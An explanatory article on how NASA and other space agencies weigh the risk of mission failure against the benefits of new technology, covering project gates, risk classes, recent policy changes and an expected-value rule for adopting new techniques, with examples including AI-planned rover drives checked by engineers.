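# How space agencies weigh the cost of failure against the benefits of new technology

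## Why one failure weighs so much in spaceflight

Space agencies are public bodies that plan, pay for and run missions beyond the Earth's atmosphere. The best known are the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) in the United States and the European Space Agency (ESA), which works for a group of European states. A few missions carry people, and the rest are robotic, such as Earth-observing satellites, orbiting telescopes, and probes and rovers sent to other planets. Engineers call the part of a mission that leaves the ground the flight system, as distinct from the antennas, computers and staff that stay behind.

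New technology, such as a lighter heat shield, an untried landing method, or software that finds its own path around rocks, can make a mission cheaper or return more science. Some missions are impossible without it. But it might also destroy the spacecraft. Agencies usually have to decide whether to fly a new technology years before launch, with little evidence, and they often reject ones that would probably have helped. Some of the reasons are physical, and others come from how the agencies work.

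### What sets a spacecraft apart

Space agencies seldom have a spare spacecraft, whereas a carmaker can crash a prototype, fix the fault and crash another. *Trusted AI on Mars*, by Steve Chien, who works on artificial intelligence at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calls the Perseverance rover "a multi-billion dollar one of a kind asset". Europa Clipper, a probe that NASA launched towards Jupiter in October 2024, cost $5.2 billion, according to *Braun*, a SpacePolicyOnline news report from March 2025. Its rocket cost $178 million. If the probe had been lost, a second rocket would have made up about three per cent of the cost of trying again, and the rest would have gone on rebuilding the probe. Very small satellites are changing this for the cheapest missions. The same report puts the launch of EZIE, a NASA mission of three shoebox-sized craft, at $1–2 million.

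Before launch, engineers can open a panel, swap a part and rerun a test, but afterwards almost nobody can reach the hardware. Astronauts did repair the Hubble Space Telescope, but Hubble's orbit was low enough for the Space Shuttle to reach, and its designers had planned for visits. Rescue is still experimental. *NASA Set Up a Major Test of Its New Strategy Under Trump* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how NASA hired a startup to save a dying space telescope in orbit, and how the attempt went badly. Operators can send new software by radio, but this only works while the spacecraft has power, can receive signals from Earth, and can run the program that loads the fix.

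Then there is distance. Mars is on average 225 million km away, the figure in JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), and radio travels at the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. The one-way delay is therefore

225,000,000 km ÷ 300,000 km/s = 750 seconds, or twelve and a half minutes.

A radio signal takes about twenty-five minutes to travel to Mars and back at the planet's average distance from Earth. A landing lasts about seven minutes from the top of the atmosphere to the ground. By the time controllers receive the signal that the descent has begun, the lander has been on the surface, intact or wrecked, for more than five minutes, so nobody on Earth can steer it. The delay also prevents people on Earth from driving a rover in real time, so they plan its route in advance as a chain of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and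 send the whole plan at once. NASA's Parker Solar Probe also had to operate on its own when it made its closest approach to the Sun on 24 December 2024. SpacePolicyOnline reports that its heat shield would not have worked unless the probe held its orientation to within half a degree.

The radio link also carries limited data, so controllers see only part of what happens on board. The computers are slow as well. Perseverance has a 133 MHz processor, which Chien estimates has about a fiftieth of the computing power of a modern phone, and scores of other critical programs share it. A technique that runs easily in a laboratory may need more computing power than is available.

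The last constraint is the shortage of earlier flights to learn from. Wang (2025) points out in *Space AI*, a survey of artificial intelligence in space, that the field developed with plentiful data, easy maintenance, fast links and frequent human supervision, all of which are scarce on space missions. The shortage also makes unreliable hardware hard to detect. A new device with a one-in-twenty chance of failing on each flight will still get through five flights in a row about three times in four (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), and most new spacecraft designs fly fewer than five times.

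### From proposal to extended mission

NASA splits a project into formulation, when the team plans the mission and matures its technology, and implementation, when it builds, launches and operates the spacecraft. The Planetary Society's *NASA's Project Life-Cycle* summarizes the process plainly. Gates, which NASA calls key decision points, separate the phases. NASA's rules for managing space flight projects (NASA, 2024) set out what a team must show at each one. The last column below is inferred from those rules and assumes that something goes wrong after the gate.

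| Gate | What the team must show | What is at stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A: concept | The idea is feasible and meets a need of the agency | Study money and the proposers' time |
| B: requirements and architecture | The plan is credible and likely achievable within its resources | More study money, and a place in the queue |
| C: preliminary design | The design meets its requirements; cost and schedule are adequate | A public commitment on cost |
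| D: final design and readiness for assembly | The project is on plan and ready to assemble and test | Built hardware and most of the development budget |
| E: readiness for launch | Spacecraft, ground systems and staff are ready | The whole spacecraft and its primary mission |
| F: closeout | The team can shut the mission down safely | The archive of data |

For many science missions, gate A is a competition. According to NASA, peers grade the proposals for experiments, then a committee at headquarters chooses among them based on scientific value, cost, management, engineering and safety. ESA's *Mission phases and project lifecycle* (2017) shows a selection review followed by an adoption review.

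One official, the Decision Authority, makes the decision at each NASA gate. NASA's Associate Administrator has this role for projects that cost more than $2 billion, carry significant radioactive material or fly people. For smaller projects, it goes to the head of the mission directorate, the headquarters division responsible for an area such as science. An independent board of experts reviews the project at most major steps and reports its findings, but does not make the decision. Everyone with a supporting role then signs a memorandum that sets what the project will deliver, at what cost and by when.

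For NASA projects of $250 million or more, the cost estimate at gate C becomes the basis of a commitment to the White House budget office and to Congress. If development costs then overrun by 30 per cent or more, the project needs a new baseline and Congress has to reauthorise it. NASA normally budgets projects of this size to have a 70 per cent chance of finishing development on time and within budget. That percentage covers only building and launching the spacecraft, so a project can meet its targets even if the spacecraft fails a week after reaching orbit. At the gates, the standard for the danger of losing the mission is "acceptable risk". What counts as acceptable depends on the mission's risk class, from A for the least tolerant missions to D for the most.

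When a mission fails, taxpayers lose money and scientists lose time, often a large part of a career. The project manager is accountable for keeping to the agreement, and the Administrator, who leads NASA, answers to the President. The mission that first flies a new technique gets some of the benefit, but later missions, whose managers do not sign the memorandum, get a good share because they can adopt a technique that another mission has already risked.

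A failure matters less once the spacecraft has done what it was built for. The primary mission is the period in which it must meet its stated objectives. Near the end of that period, according to NASA's guidance on operations, the team may apply for an extension. In an older statement republished by SpaceRef, NASA said it approved extensions only when outside scientific reviews found a strong reason to continue, and that it had significantly extended more than half of the space science missions then operating. One of them, the Extreme Ultraviolet Explorer, launched in 1992 with an agreed end date of January 1996 and won extensions in 1996 and 1998. A failure during an extension would lose only the extra science, so an extended mission is a natural time to try something risky.

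Dinner (2026) reports in *'More missions, more often'* that NASA is overhauling how it selects and develops science missions, to cut costs and fly sooner. The 2024 version of the rules was due to expire in December 2025. The names of the gates may change, but the last chance to fix the hardware will still come before launch.

### Two ways to be wrong

An agency considering a new technique can err by flying one that fails or by rejecting one that would have worked. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), the political scientist Larry Heimann based a theory of agency reliability on both kinds of error. He applied it to NASA before and after 1986, when the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

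Suppose a project manager turns down a new landing sensor, and the mission lands safely with the old one. The new sensor might have failed, in which case the refusal saved the spacecraft, or it might have worked, in which case the refusal lost the scientists a better landing site. Nobody can fly the mission again with the new sensor to find out. If the manager accepts the sensor and the lander crashes, everyone knows the same day that something went wrong, even if it takes months to establish that the sensor was to blame.

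NASA's procedures make failures more visible than missed benefits. Its index of procedural requirements includes a standing directive on reporting, investigating and recording mishaps and "close calls", so even a failure that nearly happened can start an inquiry. The index has no directive on techniques that a project declined. Teams compare design options during formulation and may keep the comparison on file, but it cannot show how a declined technique would have performed on that project's flight.

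After a crash, investigators can often find an avoidable mistake, which then looks more obvious than it did beforehand. A manager who has watched one of these inquiries has good reason to prefer the old sensor. Heimann later extended the argument in a book that compares NASA with the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. Politicians tell both agencies to avoid holding back useful technology and also to prevent major accidents. The public and elected officials have little tolerance for error, but it is hard to hold a hearing about a drug that never reached patients or a sensor that never flew.

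The pressure to avoid risk starts before any formal review. A 2011 article, *Space Exploration on a Budget Balances Risk and Innovation*, describes how teams competing for a $425 million planetary mission limited risk by relying on heritage, meaning designs that had already flown. Bruce Banerdt, a JPL scientist with a proposal in that contest, said it was tough to develop new technology from scratch without the larger budgets that pay for exhaustive testing. If proposers have already removed a new technique, reviewers never get to reject it. This makes the size of the problem hard to measure, so the claim that agencies are far too cautious is partly a guess.

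Caution may still be right in a given case. A failure can destroy the whole mission, while turning down a new technology usually loses only part of the science, so a fairly small added chance of failure can, but need not, outweigh a decent gain. Robert Braun, who heads space exploration at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, thinks agencies have become too cautious about missions without a crew. He concedes that losing one is "a problem for NASA", but nobody dies, and in SpacePolicyOnline's report he argues that if agencies avoid risk even there, they have nowhere left to take it. He adds that the tolerable risk should differ between a $10 billion telescope and a $500 million probe. Budget pressure is now another reason to take more risk. *NASA's Nicola Fox* (Welch, 2026) reports that Fox, NASA's science chief, told a conference in October 2026 that her programme is being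 asked to do more, sooner and for less, which seems hard to do using only technology that has flown before.

### Autonomy and machine learning

Much of the new technology on offer is software, which may provide autonomy or use machine learning. Autonomy is a spacecraft's ability to choose actions without waiting for commands from Earth. Machine learning is software whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing out as rules. A spacecraft can have plenty of autonomy without any machine learning, though people often confuse the two.

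Before Perseverance's Onboard Planner took over in October 2023, operators sent the rover a rigid list of instructions for the day, and time and energy could go to waste if a drive finished early. The planner reschedules activities during the day. According to Chien, by late January 2025 it had run for 429 Martian days and replanned more than 7,000 times, about sixteen times a day. It follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Roughly, it takes the requested activities in order of priority and places each one where the limits on time, energy and temperature allow. Chien's team had to make its behaviour understandable to expert rover operators with no training in AI. Written rules make this feasible because an operator who wonders why the rover skipped a photograph can trace the reason.

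On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance made the first drives on another world that an AI had planned. JPL used Anthropic's Claude models, which are vision-language models trained on large quantities of images and text. The models analysed orbital pictures and slope data, identified boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route with waypoints, a job that human planners normally do. Engineers then ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. The learned software ran on Earth and never controlled the rover, and a bad route would have had to get past the engineers' checks before reaching it.

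Rocket landings show the same split. The Falcon 9 booster steers itself down using live sensor readings and closed-loop control, continually measuring and correcting its error. Wang also discusses studies of computer-learned guidance, but those results come from simulated landings.

A reviewer can ask the engineer who wrote a rule why it is there and when it applies. Nobody wrote the rules inside a learned model, so the case for flying one rests much more on how it performs in tests and on whether its training data resemble conditions at its destination. For a planet that few spacecraft have visited, there may be little data to compare.

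## Setting how much risk a mission may take

Before NASA can judge whether a new technique is too risky for a mission, it must decide how much risk the mission may take. It assigns robotic missions to one of four risk tolerance classes, from Class A (least tolerant) to Class D (most tolerant). The rules are in a directive, *Risk Classification for NASA Payloads* (NPR 8705.4B), which took effect on 1 November 2024 (NASA, 2024).

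NASA's risk classes date from the time when the agency stopped being, in effect, a single programme to put people in space. *Modernizing NASA's Risk Classification System*, by Leitner and Hyde of Goddard Space Flight Center, traces them to the arrival of science missions that were important but not critical, on which NASA could spend less and accept more risk. The system was informal before 2004, and many earlier missions have no official record of a class. According to Leitner's *Risk classification modernization* (2023), the 2021 version, NPR 8705.4A, made the practices for each class "expectations", so a project can depart from them without a waiver but has to give its reasons.

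### How a mission gets its class

The head of the mission directorate that sponsors the mission assigns the class, with support from NASA's Chief Engineer and its Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance. The class should be assigned as early as possible in formulation, and at the latest in the memorandum that records the decision at gate B. The directorate must justify its choice in writing, and it can change the class during formulation after consulting both chiefs. A mission therefore normally has its class before its preliminary design is complete, and anyone who later proposes a new technique has to work within that class.

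An instrument may carry more risk than its spacecraft, and the directorate may give parts of a mission different risk classes if they have distinct objectives. This makes it easier to fly new technology. For example, an experimental camera could fly as Class D on a Class B spacecraft, provided that a camera failure could not cause the spacecraft to fail.

NASA lists four considerations for choosing a class:

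| Consideration | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority for the agency and the nation | Very high | High | Medium | Low |
| Length of the primary mission | Over 5 years | 3 to 5 years | 1 to 3 years | Under 1 year |
| Complexity and challenges | Very high | High | Medium | Medium to low |
| Life-cycle cost | High | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to low |

The table gives numbers only for mission length, not for cost. No formula combines the rows, and no single row is meant to decide the class. NASA's examples are that a ten-year mission could be Class C if the other considerations point that way, and a two-month mission could be Class A. The first might be a cheap satellite that repeats a routine measurement, and the second a very expensive lander on a moon of Jupiter with no second attempt. Directorates can also weigh factors outside the table, such as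 whether there will be another chance to fly.

Suppose a team proposes Dustwatch, a hypothetical $300 million orbiter that would map dust storms on Mars for two years. Its camera has flown before, but its onboard machine-learning software is new. The software would choose which pictures are worth sending, because the radio link cannot carry them all.

Dustwatch's two-year lifetime fits Class C. Its cost is probably medium, though without thresholds the directorate can only compare it with its other missions. Storm maps are useful but not urgent, so the priority is medium too. Complexity is harder to rate. An orbiter with a proven camera is fairly simple, but the software is new, nobody can service the craft, and a good launch opportunity to Mars comes only about every 26 months, so a rating of high seems reasonable. With three considerations at C and one at B, the directorate would probably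 choose Class C. If NASA later decided to time astronaut landings by Dustwatch's maps, the priority would rise and Class B or even A would fit better, even though the spacecraft would be the same.

The new software hardly affects this result. Technology is one of seven items under complexity, and novelty makes a mission more complex, which moves it towards Class A, where the tolerance for failure is lowest. A directorate that applied the table mechanically would therefore accept the least risk on its most inventive missions. Leitner argues for the reverse. He puts new technologies at the bottom of the scale, because strict inspection and control of parts hinder the changes that an immature design needs.

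### What NASA means by risk

NASA defines risk as the potential to fall short of "explicitly established and stated objectives". Each risk has three parts: a scenario that leads to the shortfall, the likelihood of that scenario, and its consequence. Analysts may express likelihood and consequence in numbers or in words, but they have to include the uncertainty in both.

In one scenario for Dustwatch, the software discards pictures of a large storm. This might happen a few times a year, and the mission would lose a little science each time. In a much less likely scenario, the software ties up the main computer, the orbiter stops pointing its solar panels at the Sun, and the mission ends.

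Because the definition starts from stated objectives, whoever writes the objectives has a good deal of influence over whether a new technique looks risky. Suppose the objective is a daily map of every large storm, and the radio link cannot carry enough pictures for that. Flying without the software is then a risk that belongs in the analysis. If the objective is a weekly map, which the old method can produce, the analysis excludes the benefit of extra maps before anyone has tested the software, and the software can only add risk.

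In the directive, the class is a stakeholder's declaration of risk tolerance, not a likelihood. Leitner and Hyde point out that the traditional classes have no probabilities of success attached, so Class C does not specify whether a one-in-ten chance of failure is acceptable.

### What changes from Class A to Class D

A mission's class affects how much protection and checking NASA expects. The differences between classes are clearest in fault tolerance, the ability to keep working after something breaks. The last column below shows Goddard's usual practice, according to Leitner and Hyde.

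| Class | Failures the design should tolerate | Backup hardware |
|---|---|---|
| A | Any critical failure that would defeat the mission's objectives, injure people or damage other property | Full |
| B | Failures that threaten the mission's success criteria, people or other property | Most systems |
| C | Failures that threaten people or other property; for mission success, as the project sees fit | Selected systems |
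| D | Only failures that threaten people or other property | Very little |

A Class D spacecraft may well have only one computer and one radio, so the mission ends if either breaks. As a Class C mission, Dustwatch could choose whether to carry a simple backup for the learned software, such as a rule that sends every tenth picture. NASA would expect a Class A mission to have some protection of this kind if losing the software meant missing an objective.

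Testing requirements loosen more gradually. The directive's Class A entry repeats the wording on launch-range safety, apparently by mistake, so it doesn't show what testing NASA expects. For Class B, NASA expects complete system testing, along with qualification tests, which establish that a design has margin and which engineers normally run on a copy that will never fly. Class C projects can mix these with protoflight tests, which put the unit that will fly through a limited set of the qualification tests and save the cost of a copy. Class D teams may test larger assemblies, or even the whole spacecraft, without testing each box first, and NASA no longer lists complete system testing. For Classes B through D, NASA still expects teams to test critical functions from end to end, with the real flight software where possible and a qualified simulator where not.

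Flight software has its own classes, which use the same letters as the risk classes. Missions in risk classes A, B and C all fly Software Class B, and only Class D missions fly Software Class C. The risk classes differ more in independent verification and validation, in which a team outside the project checks the software. NASA expects this check for its larger projects in risk classes A and B. Projects in classes C and D get it only if the head of the directorate selects them, so a machine-learning program could reach space on a Class D mission without it. A reviewer should find out early whether the directorate has asked for the check.

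The rules on launch-range safety, nuclear material, orbital debris and planetary protection are the same in every class. Planetary protection means keeping Earth's microbes off other worlds and keeping anything harmful from those worlds off Earth. A Class D team may take more risk with its own spacecraft but not with other people's safety.

The class also limits the choice of rocket. According to NASA's fact sheet on launch services, Class A payloads such as the James Webb Space Telescope fly only on rockets with a demonstrated reliability of 95 per cent. Class B and Class C missions may also use rockets with 89 per cent reliability, and Class D missions can fly on new rockets with little or no flight history. It is inconsistent for a Class C project to accept up to six extra percentage points of launch risk but reject a useful sensor because it would add half a point, unless the less reliable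 rocket saves a great deal of money.

### Missions outside the four classes

The directive does not cover vehicles that carry crews. NASA has separate human-rating requirements for them, and Leitner and Hyde explain that tolerance for risk varies little when lives are at stake. A robotic payload that rides on a crewed vehicle still gets a class. The directive also does not cover research and technology projects, because NASA manages them under different rules, though they may adopt parts of the directive. The head of a directorate may let a mission take more risk than Class D allows, or give it no class, but the common safety rules still apply.

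Leitner describes two categories below Class D at Goddard. In research and technology projects, managers expect some failures, and might accept a failure rate of 15 per cent across a whole programme. "Do No Harm" payloads have only to avoid damaging whatever carries them. If a Class D mission fails before its minimum lifetime without meeting its main requirements, NASA treats the loss as a mishap, which must be reported and investigated. It does not treat failures in the two lower categories as mishaps. This may matter more than any test requirement to a manager who dreads an inquiry, and it makes these categories well suited to technology demonstrations.

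### Criticism from NASA's own engineers

Leitner, Goddard's chief engineer for safety and mission assurance, thinks the differences between classes are more psychological and cultural than quantitative. If he had to put a number on a class, he would use the ratio of its tolerance for programmatic risk to its tolerance for technical risk. Technical risk is the danger that the spacecraft will not do its job, and programmatic risk is the danger that the project will run late, overspend or lose its funding. In Class A, he writes, NASA takes on "enormous levels" of programmatic risk to push technical risk as close to zero as possible. A Class D project has little tolerance for overruns, so it cannot reduce technical risk this way. Braun described the same trade-off to SpacePolicyOnline, saying that the cost goes up and the schedule slows as engineers reduce technical risk.

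Bordi, Hartman and Scolese (2018) go further in *A New Approach to Mission Classification and Risk Management*, arguing that risk is the same in every class and only the means of reducing it changes. A team that puts performance first spends more money to protect it, while a team with a fixed budget gives up some measurements or design life. On this view, a Class D Dustwatch need not be more likely to fail than a Class A one, but its team would promise fewer measurements or a shorter mission.

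Leitner and Hyde find no correlation between class and lifetime among 48 missions launched since 2000, nearly all of which Goddard managed. RHESSI, a Class D mission planned to last two years, lasted 16. EO-1, a Class C mission planned to last one year, lasted 21. GOES-L, a Class A weather satellite planned to last ten years, lasted ten.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the 48 were total losses, Glory and ASTRO-H, and both were Class C. Glory's rocket failed, and Goddard supplied just one instrument for ASTRO-H, so neither loss is a good test of how Goddard builds a Class C spacecraft. With so few failures, the list cannot show whether Class A missions are safer. Lifetime is also a poor measure of reliability. GOES-L, for example, stopped because it was outdated. Leitner and Hyde also cite an Aerospace Corporation study in which Class D and technology demonstration spacecraft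 tended to succeed less often. So the record gives little reason to think that the extra rigour of Class A makes spacecraft last longer than Class C ones, but Class D and technology demonstration missions may well be riskier.

Extra rigour can even do harm. Leitner and Hyde describe Class C projects that screen electronic parts to Class B or A standards. The screening stresses the parts and uses up testing time, and the spacecraft still has no backup if one breaks. Swift, a Class C telescope with about 40 per cent commercial parts, was still working after 17 years, although Leitner recalls a feeling at Goddard that it would be lucky to last two.

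Goddard now also grades standard equipment by its flight record. A component counts as Class C after at least five recent flights of three years or more, with a success rate above 80 per cent over the last five, so none of those five can have failed. Class A requires at least ten flights of seven years or more and a success rate of at least 95 per cent. Class D requires only a full set of ground tests and no flights, so every new technique has to start there. Five flights without a failure are weak evidence of reliability, though, since an unreliable device can easily complete that many.

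The same scheme covers groups of identical spacecraft. Goddard assumes that each Class C craft has a reliability of 0.8. If a mission flies five of them and needs three, the probability that at least three work is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94

This is above the 0.9 threshold, so the group counts as Class B. The calculation assumes that the spacecraft fail independently. Leitner and Hyde warn that it cannot account for a surprise solar storm or a hidden manufacturing fault, and that nobody should use it to predict reliability. The problem is worse for software, because five copies of a program have the same bugs and are likely to fail in the same conditions. Extra spacecraft therefore offer little protection against a bad program.

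### Why keep the classes

Leitner and Hyde want to modernise the classes rather than abolish them. They accept that many NASA missions will always be one-of-a-kind designs with no flight record to grade. For those missions, the agency still needs a way to decide how much checking is enough.

A class also records an agreement about acceptable failure, made before anyone knows the outcome. If a Class D spacecraft has only one computer and it fails, the manager can produce a document in which headquarters accepted that design. Without a class, each reviewer would judge acceptable risk differently, and the pressures that already make agencies cautious would probably push every project towards Class A. This happens to some extent even now. Leitner and Hyde complain that projects routinely adopt practices from a stricter class, often before the funder has agreed to pay for them.

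Cultural differences between mission classes also matter. When something goes wrong while a Class A spacecraft is being built at Goddard, NASA staff vote on every decision of the boards that review the problem. In Class B they vote only on major decisions, and in Classes C and D they take part without approving the result. This affects how fast a team can change an immature design. A mission's class works fairly well for setting how much scrutiny it gets, but it is a poor predictor of whether the spacecraft will survive.

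### How other agencies set the tolerance

ESA relies heavily on tailoring, in which each project starts from a common library of European standards, known as ECSS, and agrees with the agency which requirements to keep, relax or drop. The agency uses a much lighter set for small, low-cost demonstration satellites. A reviewer can best judge how much risk an ESA mission is taking by reading the list of requirements that the project relaxed.

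The US Department of Defense used to have a parallel system of classes in a handbook for "one of a kind" space equipment. Leitner and Hyde report that the department revised the handbook twice and retired it in 2017.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather agency, decides how much risk to accept for the satellites NASA builds for it. Its GOES-R weather satellites began as Class A. They were costly and nationally important, but NOAA could replace them, and the older satellites were working well. Shortly after the preliminary design review, NOAA moved them to Class B to contain the cost. But the project kept most of its Class A practices, and Leitner and Hyde call the change "mostly symbolic". The team had already designed a Class A spacecraft by then, so an agency that wants the savings of a lower class probably has to choose it early.

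### Reforming Class D, and NASA's policy since 2025

In December 2017 Thomas Zurbuchen, then NASA's science chief, said that the agency was in danger of over-managing its cheapest missions and suffocating innovation. SpaceNews reported that Class D science missions, which NASA limited to $150 million excluding launch, would subsequently go through fewer gates and submit only the final versions of their documents. Zurbuchen kept gate C so that he could cancel a project that no longer fitted its budget, but lowered the required confidence in cost and schedule from 70 per cent to 60. The science directorate also has a standard set of assurance requirements for Class D, so each project does not have to negotiate its own.

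NASA is still adjusting Class D. Its *2026 Astrophysics Small Explorer (SMEX) Announcement of Opportunity Program Library Change Log* (2026) includes new guidance in June on commercial electronic parts, and revised guidance for Class D missions that use several satellites. Rob Lillis, who leads ESCAPADE, a Class D mission to Mars, told Payload that taxpayers would get better value if many more science missions accepted this kind of risk, though he has an interest in the matter. Universe Today describes research in which very cheap missions often failed and could take years to produce a highly cited result.

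NASA's leaders have been calling for robotic missions to take more risk. The agency's 2025 science plan includes "informed risk-taking" among its aims. Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator in December 2025, told staff that month that he wanted a "full menu" of missions, according to the transcript in SpaceQ. It would include bespoke missions to extraordinary destinations and more missions that "accept more risk for faster discovery". His model for the riskier missions was the programme in which NASA pays companies to deliver its instruments to the Moon. He also expected that spacecraft going to Mars and beyond would have to make more decisions on board, possibly with the help of AI. In March 2026 he announced the Ignition initiatives, and The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* reports plans for up to 30 robotic landings on the Moon, starting in 2027.

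With astronauts, by contrast, NASA has become more cautious. In February 2026 Isaacman added a test flight to Artemis, the programme to return people to the Moon, two days after an independent safety panel called the existing plans too risky. CBS News reported that the change was meant to avoid missions that rely on too many untested technologies at once. So NASA is deciding how much risk to accept for machines separately from how much to accept for people, much as Braun recommends.

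Changes to the selection process may matter as much as the speeches. In October 2026 Nicola Fox, the current science chief, described a new competition for mid-sized missions in a letter to scientists, reprinted in *Faster To Science* (Cowing, 2026). Proposers will begin with the science and a proof-of-concept design, which removes about half of the material they now submit. Detailed engineering will follow in a study with Goddard or JPL, which should reveal risks early. NASA expects the competition to take about 19.5 months from the call for proposals, down from 35. Teams may have less reason to drop a new technique just to make a proposal look safe, but they will also have less time to mature it before gate B, when the mission's risk class is due.

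ExecutiveGov reports that NASA's associate administrator also became its chief engineer in a 2026 reorganisation. The chief engineer helps to set and review risk classes, and the associate administrator makes the decision at each gate for the largest projects. On those projects, one person now both advises on how much technical risk is acceptable and decides whether to accept it.

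## Calculating whether a new technique is worth its risk

A mission's risk class determines how much checking NASA expects, but not whether a project should accept a particular sensor or program. To decide that, the team has to compare what the technique would add with what it might destroy. The comparison takes six numbers and a few lines of algebra. Most of the difficulty is in estimating two of them, the chance that the technique will cause a failure and the harm that such a failure would do outside the mission.

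### The decision rule

The six numbers are:

- V, the value of the mission if it succeeds without the new technique
- p, the chance that it succeeds without the new technique
- g, the fractional gain, so that g = 0.1 makes a successful mission worth 10 per cent more
- C, the cost of developing, testing and fitting the technique, which the agency pays whether or not the mission succeeds
- q, the added failure probability, meaning here the chance that the technique destroys a mission that would otherwise have succeeded
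- L, the loss beyond the mission, meaning harm that exceeds the lost mission itself, such as cancelled programmes or lost public support

Without the technique, the mission succeeds with probability p and is worth V, or fails and costs the agency L. Its expected value, the average result over many imagined repeats, is

pV − (1 − p)L

With the technique, the mission has to survive both its old hazards and the new one, so it succeeds with probability p(1 − q). Success is now worth (1 + g)V. The expected value is

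p(1 − q)(1 + g)V − (1 − p + pq)L − C

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the expected benefit of adopting:

pV[g − q(1 + g)] − pqL − C

The term (1 − p)L has cancelled, because the old ways of failing are there either way. So L matters only for failures that the technique itself causes. The technique is worth adopting when the benefit is above zero, and dividing through by pV turns that condition into a limit on q:

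q < (g − C/(pV)) / (1 + g + L/V)

The right-hand side is the break-even failure probability. Its numerator is the gain minus the cost, with the cost expressed as a share of the mission's expected value. Its denominator is the total loss from a failure, as a multiple of that value: the mission itself (1), the extra science it would have returned (g), and the harm beyond the mission (L/V).

### A worked example

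Suppose a mission is worth $1,000 million and has a 90 per cent chance of success. A new program would make a successful mission worth 10 per cent more and would cost $10 million. All these figures are illustrative. If a failure would do no harm beyond the mission, the break-even is

(0.10 − 10/900) / (1 + 0.10 + 0) = 0.0889 / 1.10 ≈ 0.081, or 8.1 per cent

At that value of q, the chance of success falls from 90 per cent to about 82.7 per cent. The average result is 0.827 × $1,100 million − $10 million, or about $900 million, the same as without the program.

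Many engineers would refuse to accept a seven-percentage-point increase in the chance of failure for 10 per cent more science. The arithmetic is correct, so if they are right, one of the inputs must be wrong, most likely the assumption that a failure harms nothing beyond the mission itself.

| Case | Value at stake (V) | Loss beyond the mission (L) | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted at launch, no wider harm | $1,000m | 0 | 8.1% |
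| Adopted at launch, serious wider harm | $1,000m | $2,000m | 2.9% |
| Adopted halfway through | $500m | $200m | 5.2% |

In the second case, the agency would also lose two more missions of the same size after a failure, perhaps because Congress cancels them. The program is as good as before, but a failure now destroys about three times as much, so the tolerable chance of failure drops to roughly a third.

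In the third case the spacecraft has already returned half its value, and L is much smaller because losing it at this stage causes less of a scandal. The chance of completing the rest is still 90 per cent. The program still costs $10 million but now improves only half a mission, which lowers the break-even slightly, from 8.1 to 7.1 per cent if L is zero. If L had stayed at $2,000 million, the break-even would be only 1.5 per cent. Waiting therefore makes a technique easier to justify only if a late failure would do much less harm outside the mission than an early one.

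Waiting also gives up the gain from the first half. In the cases with wider harm, if q is 2 per cent, adopting at launch is worth about $24 million on average and adopting halfway about $22 million. If q is 2.5 per cent, the figures are about $10 million and $18 million. An agency well under the limit should usually adopt early, and one close to it may do better to wait.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them deserve the most effort:

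| Change to the example | Break-even q if L = 0 | Break-even q if L = $2,000m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gain of 5% instead of 10% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Gain of 20% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| Cost of $30m instead of $10m | 6.1% | 2.2% |
| 60% chance of success instead of 90% | 7.6% | 2.7% |

The mission's own reliability, p, hardly affects whether a new technique is worth its risk. The technique can only destroy or improve missions that would otherwise have succeeded, so p nearly cancels out of the comparison. Two reviewers who disagree about whether the spacecraft will survive can still agree about the technique.

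Some techniques, such as a landing sensor that helps a spacecraft avoid boulders, make a mission safer. For these, q is negative and the rule still works. A $10 million sensor that adds no science is worth flying if it cuts the chance of losing the mission by at least one percentage point when L is zero, or by at least a third of a point when L is $2,000 million. A large L should therefore make an agency less willing to risk the mission for extra science but more willing to fly new safety equipment, so it doesn't justify avoiding new technology in general.

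The rule does not cover a mission that is impossible without the new technique, because there is no V to compare against. In that case, the agency has to compare the whole mission with whatever else the money could buy.

### Estimating the added chance of failure

Estimates of the chance of failure can differ by a factor of 1,000, even inside one organisation. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

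The engineers' estimate was much closer to the actual loss rate. By July 2005, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, or about 1 in 57, by the count of The New York Times (2005). The fleet made 22 more flights safely before it retired in 2011, for a final record of 2 losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights was about one in a million on the managers' estimate and 39 per cent on the engineers'.

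Even the engineers were probably too hopeful about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA analysis, used 30 years of flight experience to estimate in hindsight how dangerous the Shuttle had been at each stage. According to collectSPACE, NASA estimated a 1 in 9 chance of catastrophe on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the loss of Challenger. If those odds are right, NASA had only about a 7 per cent chance of completing the 24 flights before that one without a loss. It did, and many people took the run of successes as proof of safety.

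Feynman describes how this happened with the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded some seals on earlier flights, in one case to a depth of a third of the seal's radius. In a test, a seal failed only when it was cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had never meant the seals to erode. Feynman saw any erosion as evidence that nobody understood the joint, and that the next flight might therefore be worse.

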